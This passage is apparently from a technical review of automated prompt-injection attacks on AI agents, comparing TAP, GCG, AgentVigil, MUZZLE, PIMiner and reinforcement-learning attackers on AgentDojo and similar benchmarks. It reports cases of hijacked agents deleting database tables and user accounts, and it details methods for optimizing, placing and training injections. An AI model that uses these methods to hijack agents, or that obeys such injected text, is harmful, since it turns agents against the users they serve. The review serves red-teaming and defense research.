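Each branch in TAP has its own history of attempts and scores, whereas the genetic search in the previous section drew on shared pools. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP produced a jailbreak for 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%. Without the check for drift, it was 72% and the search needed an average of 55.4 queries. GCG, which could run only on the open models, used about 256,000 queries per request.

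### From a forbidden answer to a correct tool call

A jailbreak succeeds when the model writes the prohibited text, whereas an attack in AgentDojo has to get the agent to make the right tool calls with the right arguments.

GCG needs a fixed target output to optimize toward. The exact tool call is a difficult target because it is a long string of names, brackets and quotation marks, and one wrong character can spoil it. Hofer and colleagues instead had a language model turn each attacker's goal into a sentence in which the agent promises to carry it out. On a reduced set of tasks, attacks succeeded about 13% of the time with this target and about 5% with the tool call. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the action, so an attack that produces only the promise still fails.

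The injection states the attacker's goal in plain words, and GCG optimizes 15 tokens before it and 15 after it. On Workspace tasks, this arrangement succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when all 30 tokens came before the goal and 3% when they all came after it. The researchers also rejected any string that would split into different tokens once inside an email, because the model would then receive a token sequence that had not been tested in the search.

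In their version of TAP, GPT-5 writes the injections and receives the agent's reply, tool calls and a score after each attempt. GPT-5-mini assigns the score based only on the agent's first response to the injection, and gives credit for partial progress. The researchers dropped the check for drift because it did not help with injections.

Both methods also have a task-universal version, which produces a prefix and suffix that can be placed around any goal. In this version, GCG lowers the average loss over a set of training tasks, and TAP's attacker model receives scores averaged over the same set.

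### Eighty task pairs

The researchers picked five user tasks and four injection tasks by hand from each AgentDojo domain, for 20 pairs per domain and 80 in all. The targets were Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two small models with downloadable weights, and GPT-5, which attackers can reach only through OpenAI's service. Each search ran four times from different random starting points. Agents can act differently from run to run, so the researchers tested each resulting injection six times, or 24 times per pair. They trained the task-universal searches on 18 pairs from Workspace, Banking and Slack, and held back the Travel domain to test the wrappers on unfamiliar tasks.

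| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| TAP, task-universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% | 1.5 |
| GCG, task-universal | 24.1% | under 1% | 21.9 |

GCG needs a model's weights, which are not available for GPT-5, so its GPT-5 results come from text optimized on the small models. The researchers did not run TAP on Gemma3-4B because they found no compatible software for that model's tool calls. The comparison between the two methods therefore relies on Qwen3-4B alone.

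A bare command stating the attacker's goal succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in Banking, but almost never in Workspace or Travel. The average success rate was roughly 11%. GCG doubled that rate and TAP quadrupled it, although task-universal GCG matched or beat TAP in Workspace.

GCG takes longer than TAP because it tests more candidates. It tested 256 strings at each of 800 steps, or 204,800 in total, while TAP's settings allow only about a hundred injections per search. A task-universal GCG search is slow because every step covers all 18 training pairs, but its result is used for every task. Four of these searches take about 88 hours, compared with 480 hours for four single-task searches on each of the 80 pairs. These running times don't reflect the price of TAP's calls to GPT-5.

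### How a low average can hide many vulnerable tasks

On GPT-5, the two versions of TAP had nearly the same average success, but the task-universal version broke 30% of the pairs at least once and the single-task version about 14%. That is 24 pairs against about 11. Dividing the average by the share of pairs broken gives the success rate within those pairs:

$$\frac{0.047}{0.30} \approx 0.16, \qquad \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32.$$

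The task-universal wrappers worked about one time in six on many tasks, while the single-task injections worked about one time in three on only a few tasks. The wrappers would be more useful to an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of strangers without knowing their tasks. An attacker who knows the victim's exact request would prefer the more reliable single-task injection.

None of the task-universal attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in Travel, so all 24 broken pairs were in the other three domains, where they made up 40% of the 60 pairs. On Qwen3-4B, the wrappers did almost as well in Travel as in the training domains. The attacks therefore carried over to an unfamiliar domain on Qwen3-4B but not on GPT-5, although Hofer and colleagues report in general terms that they carry over.

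These figures are much lower than the 75% of scenarios in which genetic search broke GPT-5 Mini without a defense, partly because the results are counted differently. A scenario counts toward the 75% if a search succeeded in it, so the closest equivalent here is the 14% of pairs that single-task TAP broke at least once, not the 4.5% average. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-5 Mini, and the genetic search could try more injections per scenario.

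### Random swaps did as well as gradients

Hofer and colleagues tested what the gradient contributed by replacing GCG's lists of promising tokens with random ones and leaving everything else unchanged. On the Slack and Workspace tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The random version also succeeded at least once on 67% of the pairs, compared with 50% for the gradient version.

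*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) had reported a similar result for jailbreaks. With equal budgets against Llama 2, random local search succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

Only the proposals are random in these tests. The program still computes the loss of every candidate and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. Random text without this selection did much worse on the agent tasks. An attacker therefore needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, but not its weights.

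Low loss also does not always mean that an attack will succeed. Nurlanov and colleagues saved varied candidates throughout the search, then checked which ones produced a forbidden answer. This, together with a stricter loss and several final attempts, raised the success rate against Llama 2 from 42% to 80%.

That result complicates Hofer and colleagues' explanation for TAP's lead, that meaningful sentences sway an agent better than carefully chosen tokens. GCG selects strings by how likely they make the agent to promise compliance, while TAP selects injections by a score for what the agent did. Some of TAP's advantage may come from this more direct feedback. The experiment was not a fair test of the explanation because the two methods received different feedback.

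### Errors of the judge model

TAP's feedback also had problems. On Qwen3-4B, the GPT-5-mini judge recognized every real success (100% recall), but only 52.3% of its "success" verdicts were correct (52.3% precision).

The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks. Since the judge missed no real success, all its errors were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 53.1%, so false alarms made up 46.9% of all verdicts. They also made up 47.7% of the "success" verdicts, because precision was 52.3%. The share of all verdicts that were "success" is therefore

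$$\frac{0.469}{0.477} \approx 0.98.$$

A judge that marks 98% of injections as successful will miss few that actually succeed. On GPT-5, its accuracy was 85.9%, mainly because most attacks failed and it recognized many of those failures, but its precision was only 29.4%.

The judge's task explains some of this. The judge scores the agent's first response and gives high scores for intent, so an agent that agrees to send an email but gets the address wrong looks like a success. The search also selects for high judge scores, so the final injections probably include many that the judge overrated.

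AgentDojo's own program decides whether an attack succeeded, so these errors do not inflate the 45.2%. They may well have lowered it, because TAP stops when the average score passes a threshold, and a mistakenly high score can end the search with an injection that doesn't work.

Many jailbreak studies have no such program and base their reported results on a judge model, so the judge's errors matter more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human ratings of 596 responses. Three general-purpose models had recalls between 6% and 65%, so the success rate measured on the same responses would vary widely with the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that attacks that sample many responses benefit most from the judge's false alarms, and that correcting for this can change which attack looks strongest.

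A search can avoid the problem by counting real successes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that generates new injections for each agent and defense. Their program plants one injection where the agent will encounter it during several user tasks, then counts the tasks in which the agent obeys. The count ranks injections, as TAP's score is meant to, but it measures what the agent does. The attacker must be able to observe those successes, for example by seeing payments arrive.

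### Stronger attackers and attackers that refuse

Hofer and colleagues repeated all the TAP tests with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker model.

| Attack and target | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task, Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Task-universal, Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Single-task, GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Task-universal, GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

A wrapper that works for any goal seems much harder to write than an injection for one known case. With the weaker attacker, task-universal TAP falls well below task-universal GCG, which reached 24.1% on the same model. The finding that language-model search beats gradient search therefore depends on which attacker model is used. The task-universal figures come from only four wrappers per attacker, so one unusually good or bad wrapper could change them considerably.

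Jailbreak tests show a similar trend on a larger scale. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, measuring each model's general capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost in proportion to its MMLU-Pro score, and success against a target dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. A few early Llama models resisted attacks better than expected from their scores, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training.

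Attacker models also sometimes refused to write injections. Some refusals broke the required format, so the search had nothing to test. Others followed the format but had a refusal where the injection should have been. In a third kind, the attacker wrote an injection that openly warned the agent about the attack.

Empty injections and refusals count as failed attacks, so an attacker model that often refuses makes the target look more secure. Even after the researchers reduced these failures, they made up about 23% of outcomes with GPT-5-mini as the attacker. GPT-5 refused less often, so the comparison of attackers reflects refusal rates as well as skill. Refusals could account for much of the modest single-task gap on Qwen3-4B, but they are unlikely to explain the task-universal gap. Losing a quarter of the wrappers would lower the average by about a quarter, and the actual drop was more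 than three quarters.

### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a commercial model's weights might try to optimize text on a small open model and then use it on the commercial model. Hofer and colleagues tested this approach by trying GCG text optimized on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and included only searches that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B, so the first row of the table is higher than the earlier averages.

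| Target | Single-task text | Task-universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, size mattered less than one might expect. A model with almost 60 times as many parameters still followed about a quarter of the injections. The injections almost never transferred to models outside the family. The task-universal text lost less of its success on the larger Qwen models than the task-specific text did, perhaps because it did not depend on the details of one task.

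The first GCG study, by Zou and colleagues, had reported much better results. Strings from small open models had success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% on Claude. Within months, Mehrotra and colleagues took 50 GCG strings that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on other models. Four worked on GPT-3.5 and none worked on GPT-4. They suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG, and that text without natural meaning is less likely to transfer anyway.

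The choice of source model probably matters too. Zou and colleagues optimized on several models at once, while Hofer and colleagues used one and acknowledge that using more might improve transfer. In jailbreak tests by Nurlanov and colleagues, adding Llama 3 to the source models raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%.

Attacks also transfer better when they were developed against a more robust model, as the Gray Swan contest showed. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from each model on all the others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model is therefore one of the least promising sources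 of transferable attacks.

The transfer test covered only GCG text, but TAP's results suggest that readable text effective against a weak model might also fail to transfer. On Qwen3-4B, injections written as overriding commands often worked at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such commands, and the injections that worked on it resembled ordinary content relevant to the user's task. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user a clarifying question before acting, which stops attacks that depend on the agent acting without checking first.

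Attacks optimized on small models sometimes transfer to other models. *SEAL* (2026) optimized misleading tool descriptions on small open models, and one of its two kinds of attack remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5. An attacker model can also transfer to a new target when fixed text does not, because it writes a new injection for each case. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. With no further training, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts.

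### Newer models and other tasks

GPT-5 was the strongest target in the comparison, but newer models have since replaced it. Yin and colleagues tested two of these, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, on AgentDojo. A static injection never succeeded against either model, and neither did any of the ten injections per case from an untrained Qwen3-4B attacker. After training, the same small attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 72.5% of cases on GPT-5.6-Luna and 29.9% on GPT-5.6-Terra. An attacker with suitable training evidently does not need great general capability.

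These results don't show how well TAP would work today, because both attacker and target models have improved. The closest evidence is the agent-team search by Kurakin and colleagues, which used newer models on both sides but had a larger budget and mostly tested whether agents could be made to take harmless actions.

The results also depend on how much the chosen user requests leave open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three kinds: those that specify the action and all its details, those that leave the details to a document, and those that tell the agent to do whatever the document asks. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind. Five hand-picked user tasks per domain may include many or few such requests, which would change the average success rate.

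AgentDojo has a flaw that also matters here. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some injections overwrite information the agent needs, so the agent cannot complete the user's task even if it resists the attack. The bill-paying task that CaMeL's guarantees exclude is one example. In a successful attack that Hofer and colleagues describe, on a bill-reading task, GPT-5 flagged the account number as apparently wrong and requested confirmation, but still used the attacker's details.

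## Search that reuses what it has learned: AgentVigil, MUZZLE and PIMiner

Single-task TAP discards its history when it moves to a new case, although wording that worked on one email might well work on the next. Kurakin and colleagues found that attackers did much better when they could reuse a shared collection of earlier successes. Three black-box systems build some form of reuse into the search. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a scored pool of general-purpose injections. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) records how the target agent moves through a website and uses the recording to decide where to plant text. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) introduces PIMiner, which writes notes on what worked and uses them on new cases and new models.

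### AgentVigil: fuzzing with a pool of injections

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. It suits commercial agents because the tester doesn't need to see inside the program. Wang, Siu and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the same kind of agent on similar tasks but learns only whether each attack worked, for example by checking whether the stolen data arrived.

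Like AutoDojo, AgentVigil tests each injection on many tasks and uses the share that succeed, which guides the search better than a single yes or no. The injections are templates, with blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. The search runs as follows:

1. Test a starting collection of templates, which the researchers gathered from papers, websites and their own ideas, and score each one.
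2. Choose one or two templates to develop.
3. Have a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, shorten, expand or rephrase the template, imitate its style, or combine two templates.
4. Test the new version on a sample of tasks, add it to the pool with its score, and return to step 2.

If a template succeeds on $s$ of $n$ tasks, and $b$ of those successes are on tasks that nothing had broken before, its score is

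$$q = \frac{s}{n} + c\,\frac{b}{n}.$$

The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus for covering new tasks. Without the bonus, the pool could fill with templates that all work on the same easy tasks.

Step 2 involves a familiar dilemma. Developing the best template so far (exploitation) will probably produce another good one, but a neglected template with a middling score may have more room to improve (exploration). AgentVigil picks the template with the highest value of

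$$U_i = q_i + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V+1)}{v_i+\epsilon}},$$

where $v_i$ counts the times the search has already developed template $i$ or its descendants, $V$ is the total of these counts over the pool, $C$ sets the weight of exploration, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose template A has a score of 0.50 and a count of 20, template B has a score of 0.35 and a count of 2, the total is 40, and $C$ is 0.2. Then

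$$U_A = 0.50 + 0.2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 41}{20}} \approx 0.59, \qquad U_B = 0.35 + 0.2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 41}{2}} \approx 0.62.$$

The search develops B, despite its lower score. This raises B's count to 3 and lowers its value to about 0.57, which puts A ahead of B again. The search then adds the new version of B to the pool with its own score.

The researchers call this Monte Carlo tree search because the program records which template came from which and adds each new test to the counts of all the tested template's ancestors. Full Monte Carlo tree search also passes results back up the tree, so a template with successful descendants rises in value. AgentVigil uses a reduced form that passes up only the counts, and a template keeps its own score however its descendants perform.

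### How much of AgentVigil's success came from the search

Wang, Siu and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a benchmark for web agents that work with pages containing both text and images. They split the cases at random, ran the search on one part and held out the other.

| | AgentDojo, o3-mini | VWA-adv, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used in the search | 142 | 99 |
| Cases held back | 173 | 100 |
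| New injections written | 30 | 100 |
| Success of the benchmark's hand-written attacks | 38% | 36% |
| Success of the starting collection | 63% | 54% |
| Success after the search | 71% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, the starting collection of known tricks accounts for 25 of the 33 points gained over the hand-written attacks, and on VWA-adv it accounts for 18 of 34. The search added the rest. It was short, particularly on AgentDojo, where each of the 30 new injections ran on only a quarter of the tasks.

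An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, supports this reading. When the researchers started from AgentDojo's hand-written messages instead of their own collection, progress stopped after about four rounds. When they replaced the scoring and selection rules with random choice, progress was markedly slower. They replaced both rules together, so the result doesn't show what the tree search contributed by itself. They also didn't vary the model that rewrites the templates, though they expect small models to suffice because the edits are simple.

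On the held-back cases, at least one of the five highest-scoring injections from the AgentDojo search succeeded 65% of the time against o3-mini, compared with 34% for the hand-written attacks. The five injections transferred unevenly to other models. On the same cases, they reached 43% on GPT-4o-mini but did worse than the hand-written attacks on GPT-4o (19% versus 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% versus 8%). The researchers suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to simpler wording.

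Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks can make it look much stronger than it is, as one small experiment shows. With prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, the injections already found for undefended o3-mini succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 21% for AgentDojo's hand-written attacks. When the researchers reran the whole search with the defense in place, success rose to 74%, slightly above the rate with no defense. However, the rerun also rescored the starting collection of templates, so some of the increase may have come from templates already in it.

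All of the models in these tests have since been replaced, and the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### MUZZLE: finding a place for the text

In VWA-adv, people had already chosen where each injection would go, and AgentVigil improved only the wording. On a working website, choosing where to put the injection is a large part of the attacker's problem, because the attacker can't edit most of a page and the agent may never look at the rest.

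MUZZLE runs in The Zoo, a sandbox from Mozilla with working copies of several connected web applications. Syros and colleagues used a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a company database. MUZZLE can reset these after each run, and it tests attacks from beginning to end: the agent logs in, browses, reads the planted text and, if the attack works, carries out the harmful action. MUZZLE doesn't need the model's weights, but it reads all the traffic between a local copy of the agent and its language model, which gives it far more information than the yes or no available to AgentVigil.

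MUZZLE first runs the agent on its legitimate task, without an attack, and records every page element it uses. The Summarizer component condenses the recording into a list of steps. The Grafter component ranks the places where an injection could go by how visible they are to the agent, what access an attacker would need and how much text would fit. MUZZLE also gives the agent the attacker's goal as if a user had requested it. If the goal is to add a stranger to a code repository, this run shows which pages and forms are involved, and the injection can later include directions for using them.

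Next, an attacking agent posts a placeholder in the top-ranked place, such as a comment on the repository, and the target repeats its task. MUZZLE saves the first request to the language model that contains the placeholder. It can then test a candidate injection with only one query to the model, by inserting the candidate into the saved request and checking whether the model's next step departs from the user's task. The component that writes the candidates adapts PAIR, a jailbreak method in which an attacker model repeatedly revises one attempt in response to feedback.

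MUZZLE then places a promising candidate on the site for a full run. If the attack fails, a judge model uses the recording to work out why. If the agent read the injection and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the text never reached the agent's context, or was cut off, MUZZLE moves to the next place on the list. A search that records only success or failure can't distinguish these two cases and may keep rewording text that the agent never reads.

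### What MUZZLE achieved

The main test ran each of 11 attacker goals five times against an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent took up the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. Syros and colleagues then tried two other models on the forum tasks and another agent design on the code-hosting tasks, which added 26 successes in 45 runs. The paper reports these 44 successful runs as "distinct" attacks, but several had the same goal, so the figure is not a count of separate weaknesses.

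Three of the successful attacks crossed from one application to another. In two of them, an agent that was supposed to browse marketplace listings went to the company database, logged in with stored credentials and deleted a table.

How often an agent finished an attack it had started depended on the model. GPT-4o often began pursuing the attacker's goal and then returned to the user's task. It deleted the user's forum account in one of five runs, while GPT-4.1 did so in four. Attack success also depended on the agent's design. Agent-E splits the work between a planner and a separate model that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it had no information about what a hijacked browser model was doing. On the code-hosting tasks, attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 runs against Agent-E and 3 of 15 against a single-model design.

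Revising failed attempts helped mainly by turning partial hijackings into complete ones. After the first round, 40 of the 55 main runs had produced at least a partial hijacking, and 9 had produced a complete one. Up to five further rounds raised the number with at least a partial hijacking only to 43, but doubled the number with a complete one to 18. The evaluation included no attacker that retried without analyzing its failures, so some of the increase may reflect extra attempts.

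The researchers also tested the parts of MUZZLE separately, on a single goal with five runs per setting and no revision. Every attack failed when the location was random or fixed. The fixed location was an issue title, which was too short to hold the injections, so it was a weak baseline. At the location the Grafter chose, a plain instruction and a template from earlier work failed in every run, while MUZZLE's own text partly hijacked the agent in three runs and completed the attack in two. The effect of the wording on partial success looks real. The two complete successes are weaker evidence, because the same configuration had produced none in the first round of the main test.

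MUZZLE compares its attacks with those in WASP, an earlier benchmark of hand-written attacks on web agents. MUZZLE's text succeeded in 86.7% of 30 runs and WASP's template in 20%. But the comparison used goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, so the 86.7% shows how reliably a known attack works when repeated. The 18 successes in 55 runs are a better guide to how often MUZZLE finds a working attack.

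MUZZLE has no fixed query limit and continues until it succeeds or runs out of places to try. One representative successful search took about 15 minutes. The attacking components all used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. MUZZLE was not tested with weaker or stronger attacking models, so we can't tell how much the result depends on these two. Two of the three target models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old, and none of the agents had a dedicated defense against injections.

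Syros and colleagues afterward ran nine detectors on recorded pages that contained successful injection text. A detector from Protect AI flagged 90% of them, but it also flagged 98% of the clean pages. Among the detectors that raised few false alarms, the best caught 32%. The search had not used these detectors, so this was a static test, and the detectors performed poorly even without an attacker trying to evade them.

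### PIMiner: written notes in place of training

A trained attacker improves over thousands of attempts because each success changes its weights. Wang, Yin and colleagues argue that search methods lag behind mainly because they have no equivalent way of accumulating experience. PIMiner leaves the attacker model's weights alone and stores the experience as text. It has three levels of memory:

- A strategy library, kept from one target to the next. Each file describes one kind of attack, with a general recipe, examples, the models and tasks it suits, and the conditions under which it fails.
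- A summary of earlier cases from the same dataset against the same target, limited to 20,000 characters.
- The full history of attempts on the current case.

A second model, the router, reads short summaries of the library's files and picks up to three for each case, because it would be expensive for the attacker model to read the whole library before every attempt. The attacker reads the chosen files, writes an injection, studies the result and revises, for at most ten attempts. After the last case, a third model, the digester, updates the library. It adds a successful attack to an existing file if the trick is the same, widens the file's description if the trick worked in a new setting, and creates a new file only if the trick is new. It also reviews the failures and narrows any description that was too broad.

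The library starts empty. The researchers filled it using 20 AgentDojo cases and 20 from IPIArena, a benchmark from the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed. They attacked each set on four models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That allows at most $8 \times 20 \times 10 = 1{,}600$ attempts, whereas a trained attacker often requires tens of thousands. This produced ten files describing seven strategies, two of which supplied about 80% of the successful examples. Another had worked only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

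They then froze the library and tested it on new cases, 21 from IPIArena and 30 from AgentDojo. The table gives success within ten attempts for five of the nine targets.

| Target | Used to build the library | IPIArena | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 81.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
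| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The strategies carried over to models that weren't used to build the library, except for Claude Opus 4.5, where only one case in each benchmark succeeded. The samples are small enough that a single IPIArena case changes the success rate by almost five points. The limit of ten attempts also understates what the attacker knows, because on later cases it can read what happened on earlier ones against the same target.

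These targets were already no longer new in August 2026. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, was newer than every Claude model it attacked, and the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models tested all have successors. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is a reason not to assume that the higher rates apply to those successors.

### Memory or a stronger attacker?

Wang, Yin and colleagues compared PIMiner with TAP and with PISmith, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

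| Target | TAP, InjecAgent | PISmith, InjecAgent | PIMiner, InjecAgent | PISmith, AgentDojo | PIMiner, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 8 | 100 | 100 | 38 | 53 |

PIMiner appears to match PISmith on InjecAgent and nearly match it on AgentDojo, where they average 63% and 66% respectively. But the researchers took the TAP and PISmith figures from the paper that introduced PISmith and did not rerun either method. The PISmith and PIMiner figures count success within ten attempts, while the TAP figures do not. TAP also used a different attacker model from PIMiner, and Hofer and colleagues found that a better attacker model could raise TAP's success severalfold. The increase from TAP's 8% to PIMiner's 100% on GPT-5-nano therefore can't be credited to memory alone.

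The ablation is more informative because it holds the attacker fixed. The researchers compared the full system with the same attacker limited to the history of the current case, using IPIArena and four targets that had not been used to build the library. The two longer-lasting memories together raised success by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing either memory lowered success. The router cut how much the attacker read by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet. It lowered success by 1.2 points with Haiku, the weaker attacker, and raised it by 7.5 points with Sonnet. Memory therefore helps substantially, but much less than the comparison with TAP suggests.

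The library can also help attackers that had no part in writing it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran PAIR against GPT-4o-mini, access to the library raised its successes from 3 cases (14%) to 11 (52%). This is evidence that the notes contain something reusable, although here a weak attacker was using notes written by a strong one, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker that starts with an empty library may also have prior knowledge. The researchers say that the strategies build on published techniques, which a recent language model is likely to have seen in training.

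Whether PIMiner costs less depends on which expenses are counted. The researchers estimate that building the library costs about \$20, but this covers only queries to the target models. They treat the attacker, router and digester as free to someone with a Claude Code subscription. At ordinary prices, they estimate that these would cost \$115, \$7 and \$5, bringing the total to about \$147. For comparison, they say that target queries for a trained attacker can cost more than \$100 on a model such as GPT-5, excluding the computing needed for training. PIMiner clearly saves on target queries, but it is less certain to save money overall on a single target. Its main economic advantage is that the same library can be tried on the next model without paying to build it again.

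## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning: RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith

Reinforcement learning stores experience in the attacker model's weights rather than in written notes, as PIMiner does. Most of the computation happens during training. The trained attacker can then write an injection for a new task directly, while TAP has to start another search.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, counted queries for both approaches against the same target. Training their attacker took 15,000 queries, and testing it took another 10 per case. TAP needed no training but used 48.3 queries per case on average. At these rates, training pays for itself after about

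$$\frac{15{,}000}{48.3 - 10} \approx 392 \text{ cases.}$$

The test had 1,700 cases, so the trained attacker used 32,000 queries in all and TAP about 82,000. These counts exclude the computing needed to train the attacker. Once training is included, search takes far less computing for a single attack on one known agent.

### AdvAgent, an early example

In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker against web agents before the current methods existed. GPT-4 wrote ten candidate injections for each training task, which the researchers ran on the target and sorted into successes and failures. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to imitate the successes. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of successful and failed injections to make the model more likely to write the successful ones and less likely to write the failed ones.

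They selected 440 website tasks, trained on 240 and tested on the other 200. The attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time against a web agent built on GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. With imitation alone, the success rate had been 69.5%.

The 97.5% success rate is now mainly of historical interest. The target is several generations old, and the attacker could edit the page's hidden code. An attack counted as successful as soon as the agent took one wrong step, such as entering the wrong company in a share order. Injections that worked on GPT-4V succeeded 18% of the time when the same agent used Gemini 1.5, but an attacker trained on Gemini 1.5 reached 99.8%.

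### Learning from a group of attempts

AdvAgent learned from attempts collected before training. Three later systems produce new attempts throughout training, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024 that became popular for teaching models mathematics. One step works as follows:

1. Give the attacker model a task and an attacker's goal, and sample a group of different injections.
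2. Run the target on each one.
3. Assign a reward $r_i$ to each injection, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Compute how much better or worse each injection did than its group (its advantage).
5. Adjust the attacker's weights so that injections with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of the change.

The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

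Suppose the group has eight injections and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful injection gets an advantage of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx 2.65$, and each failure gets $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

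Groups of failures are the normal case against a well-defended model. If each injection has a probability $s$ of success, the chance that a group of $K$ contains both outcomes is

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

If each injection has a 1% chance of success, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand does. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

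*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presented RL-Hammer, and *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presented AutoInject. PISmith also appeared in 2026. The systems differ in how they treat the KL penalty, the part of standard GRPO that discourages the attacker from drifting far from the original language model.

| | RL-Hammer | AutoInject | PISmith |
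|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen3 4B |
| Text it writes | Whole injection | Suffix of up to 30 tokens | Whole injection |
| One training run covers | Many tasks | One task pair | Many tasks |
| KL penalty | Removed | Kept | Replaced by an entropy bonus |
| Answer to sparse rewards | An easier second target | Comparisons between failures | More varied attempts, more weight on rare successes |

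### RL-Hammer: an easy target and a hard one together

Wen and colleagues first tried standard GRPO. The attacker reached about 60% success against undefended Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against the smaller Meta-SecAlign model (8B). Training first on the easy model and then on a hard one also failed, because by the time of the switch the attacker had specialized in attacks that worked only on the easy one. Partway through training on the easy model, however, a few of its attacks had happened to work on the hard model too.

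RL-Hammer therefore attacks both models from the start, with a reward of

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the injection works on both,} \\ \alpha & \text{if it works only on the hard target,} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it works only on the easy target,} \\ 0 & \text{if it works on neither.} \end{cases}$$

A later defense paper, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), weights the two targets 3 to 1, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.75$. An injection that works only on the easy model then receives a reward of 0.25, which distinguishes it from injections that fail on both.

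Removing the KL penalty also helped, and even a small penalty left the attacker noticeably weaker. The last technique is to reward a successful injection only if the attacker has enclosed it in the required markers. Without this rule, the attacker began producing extremely long, repetitive text. When the researchers instead gave a separate reward for correct format, the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack.

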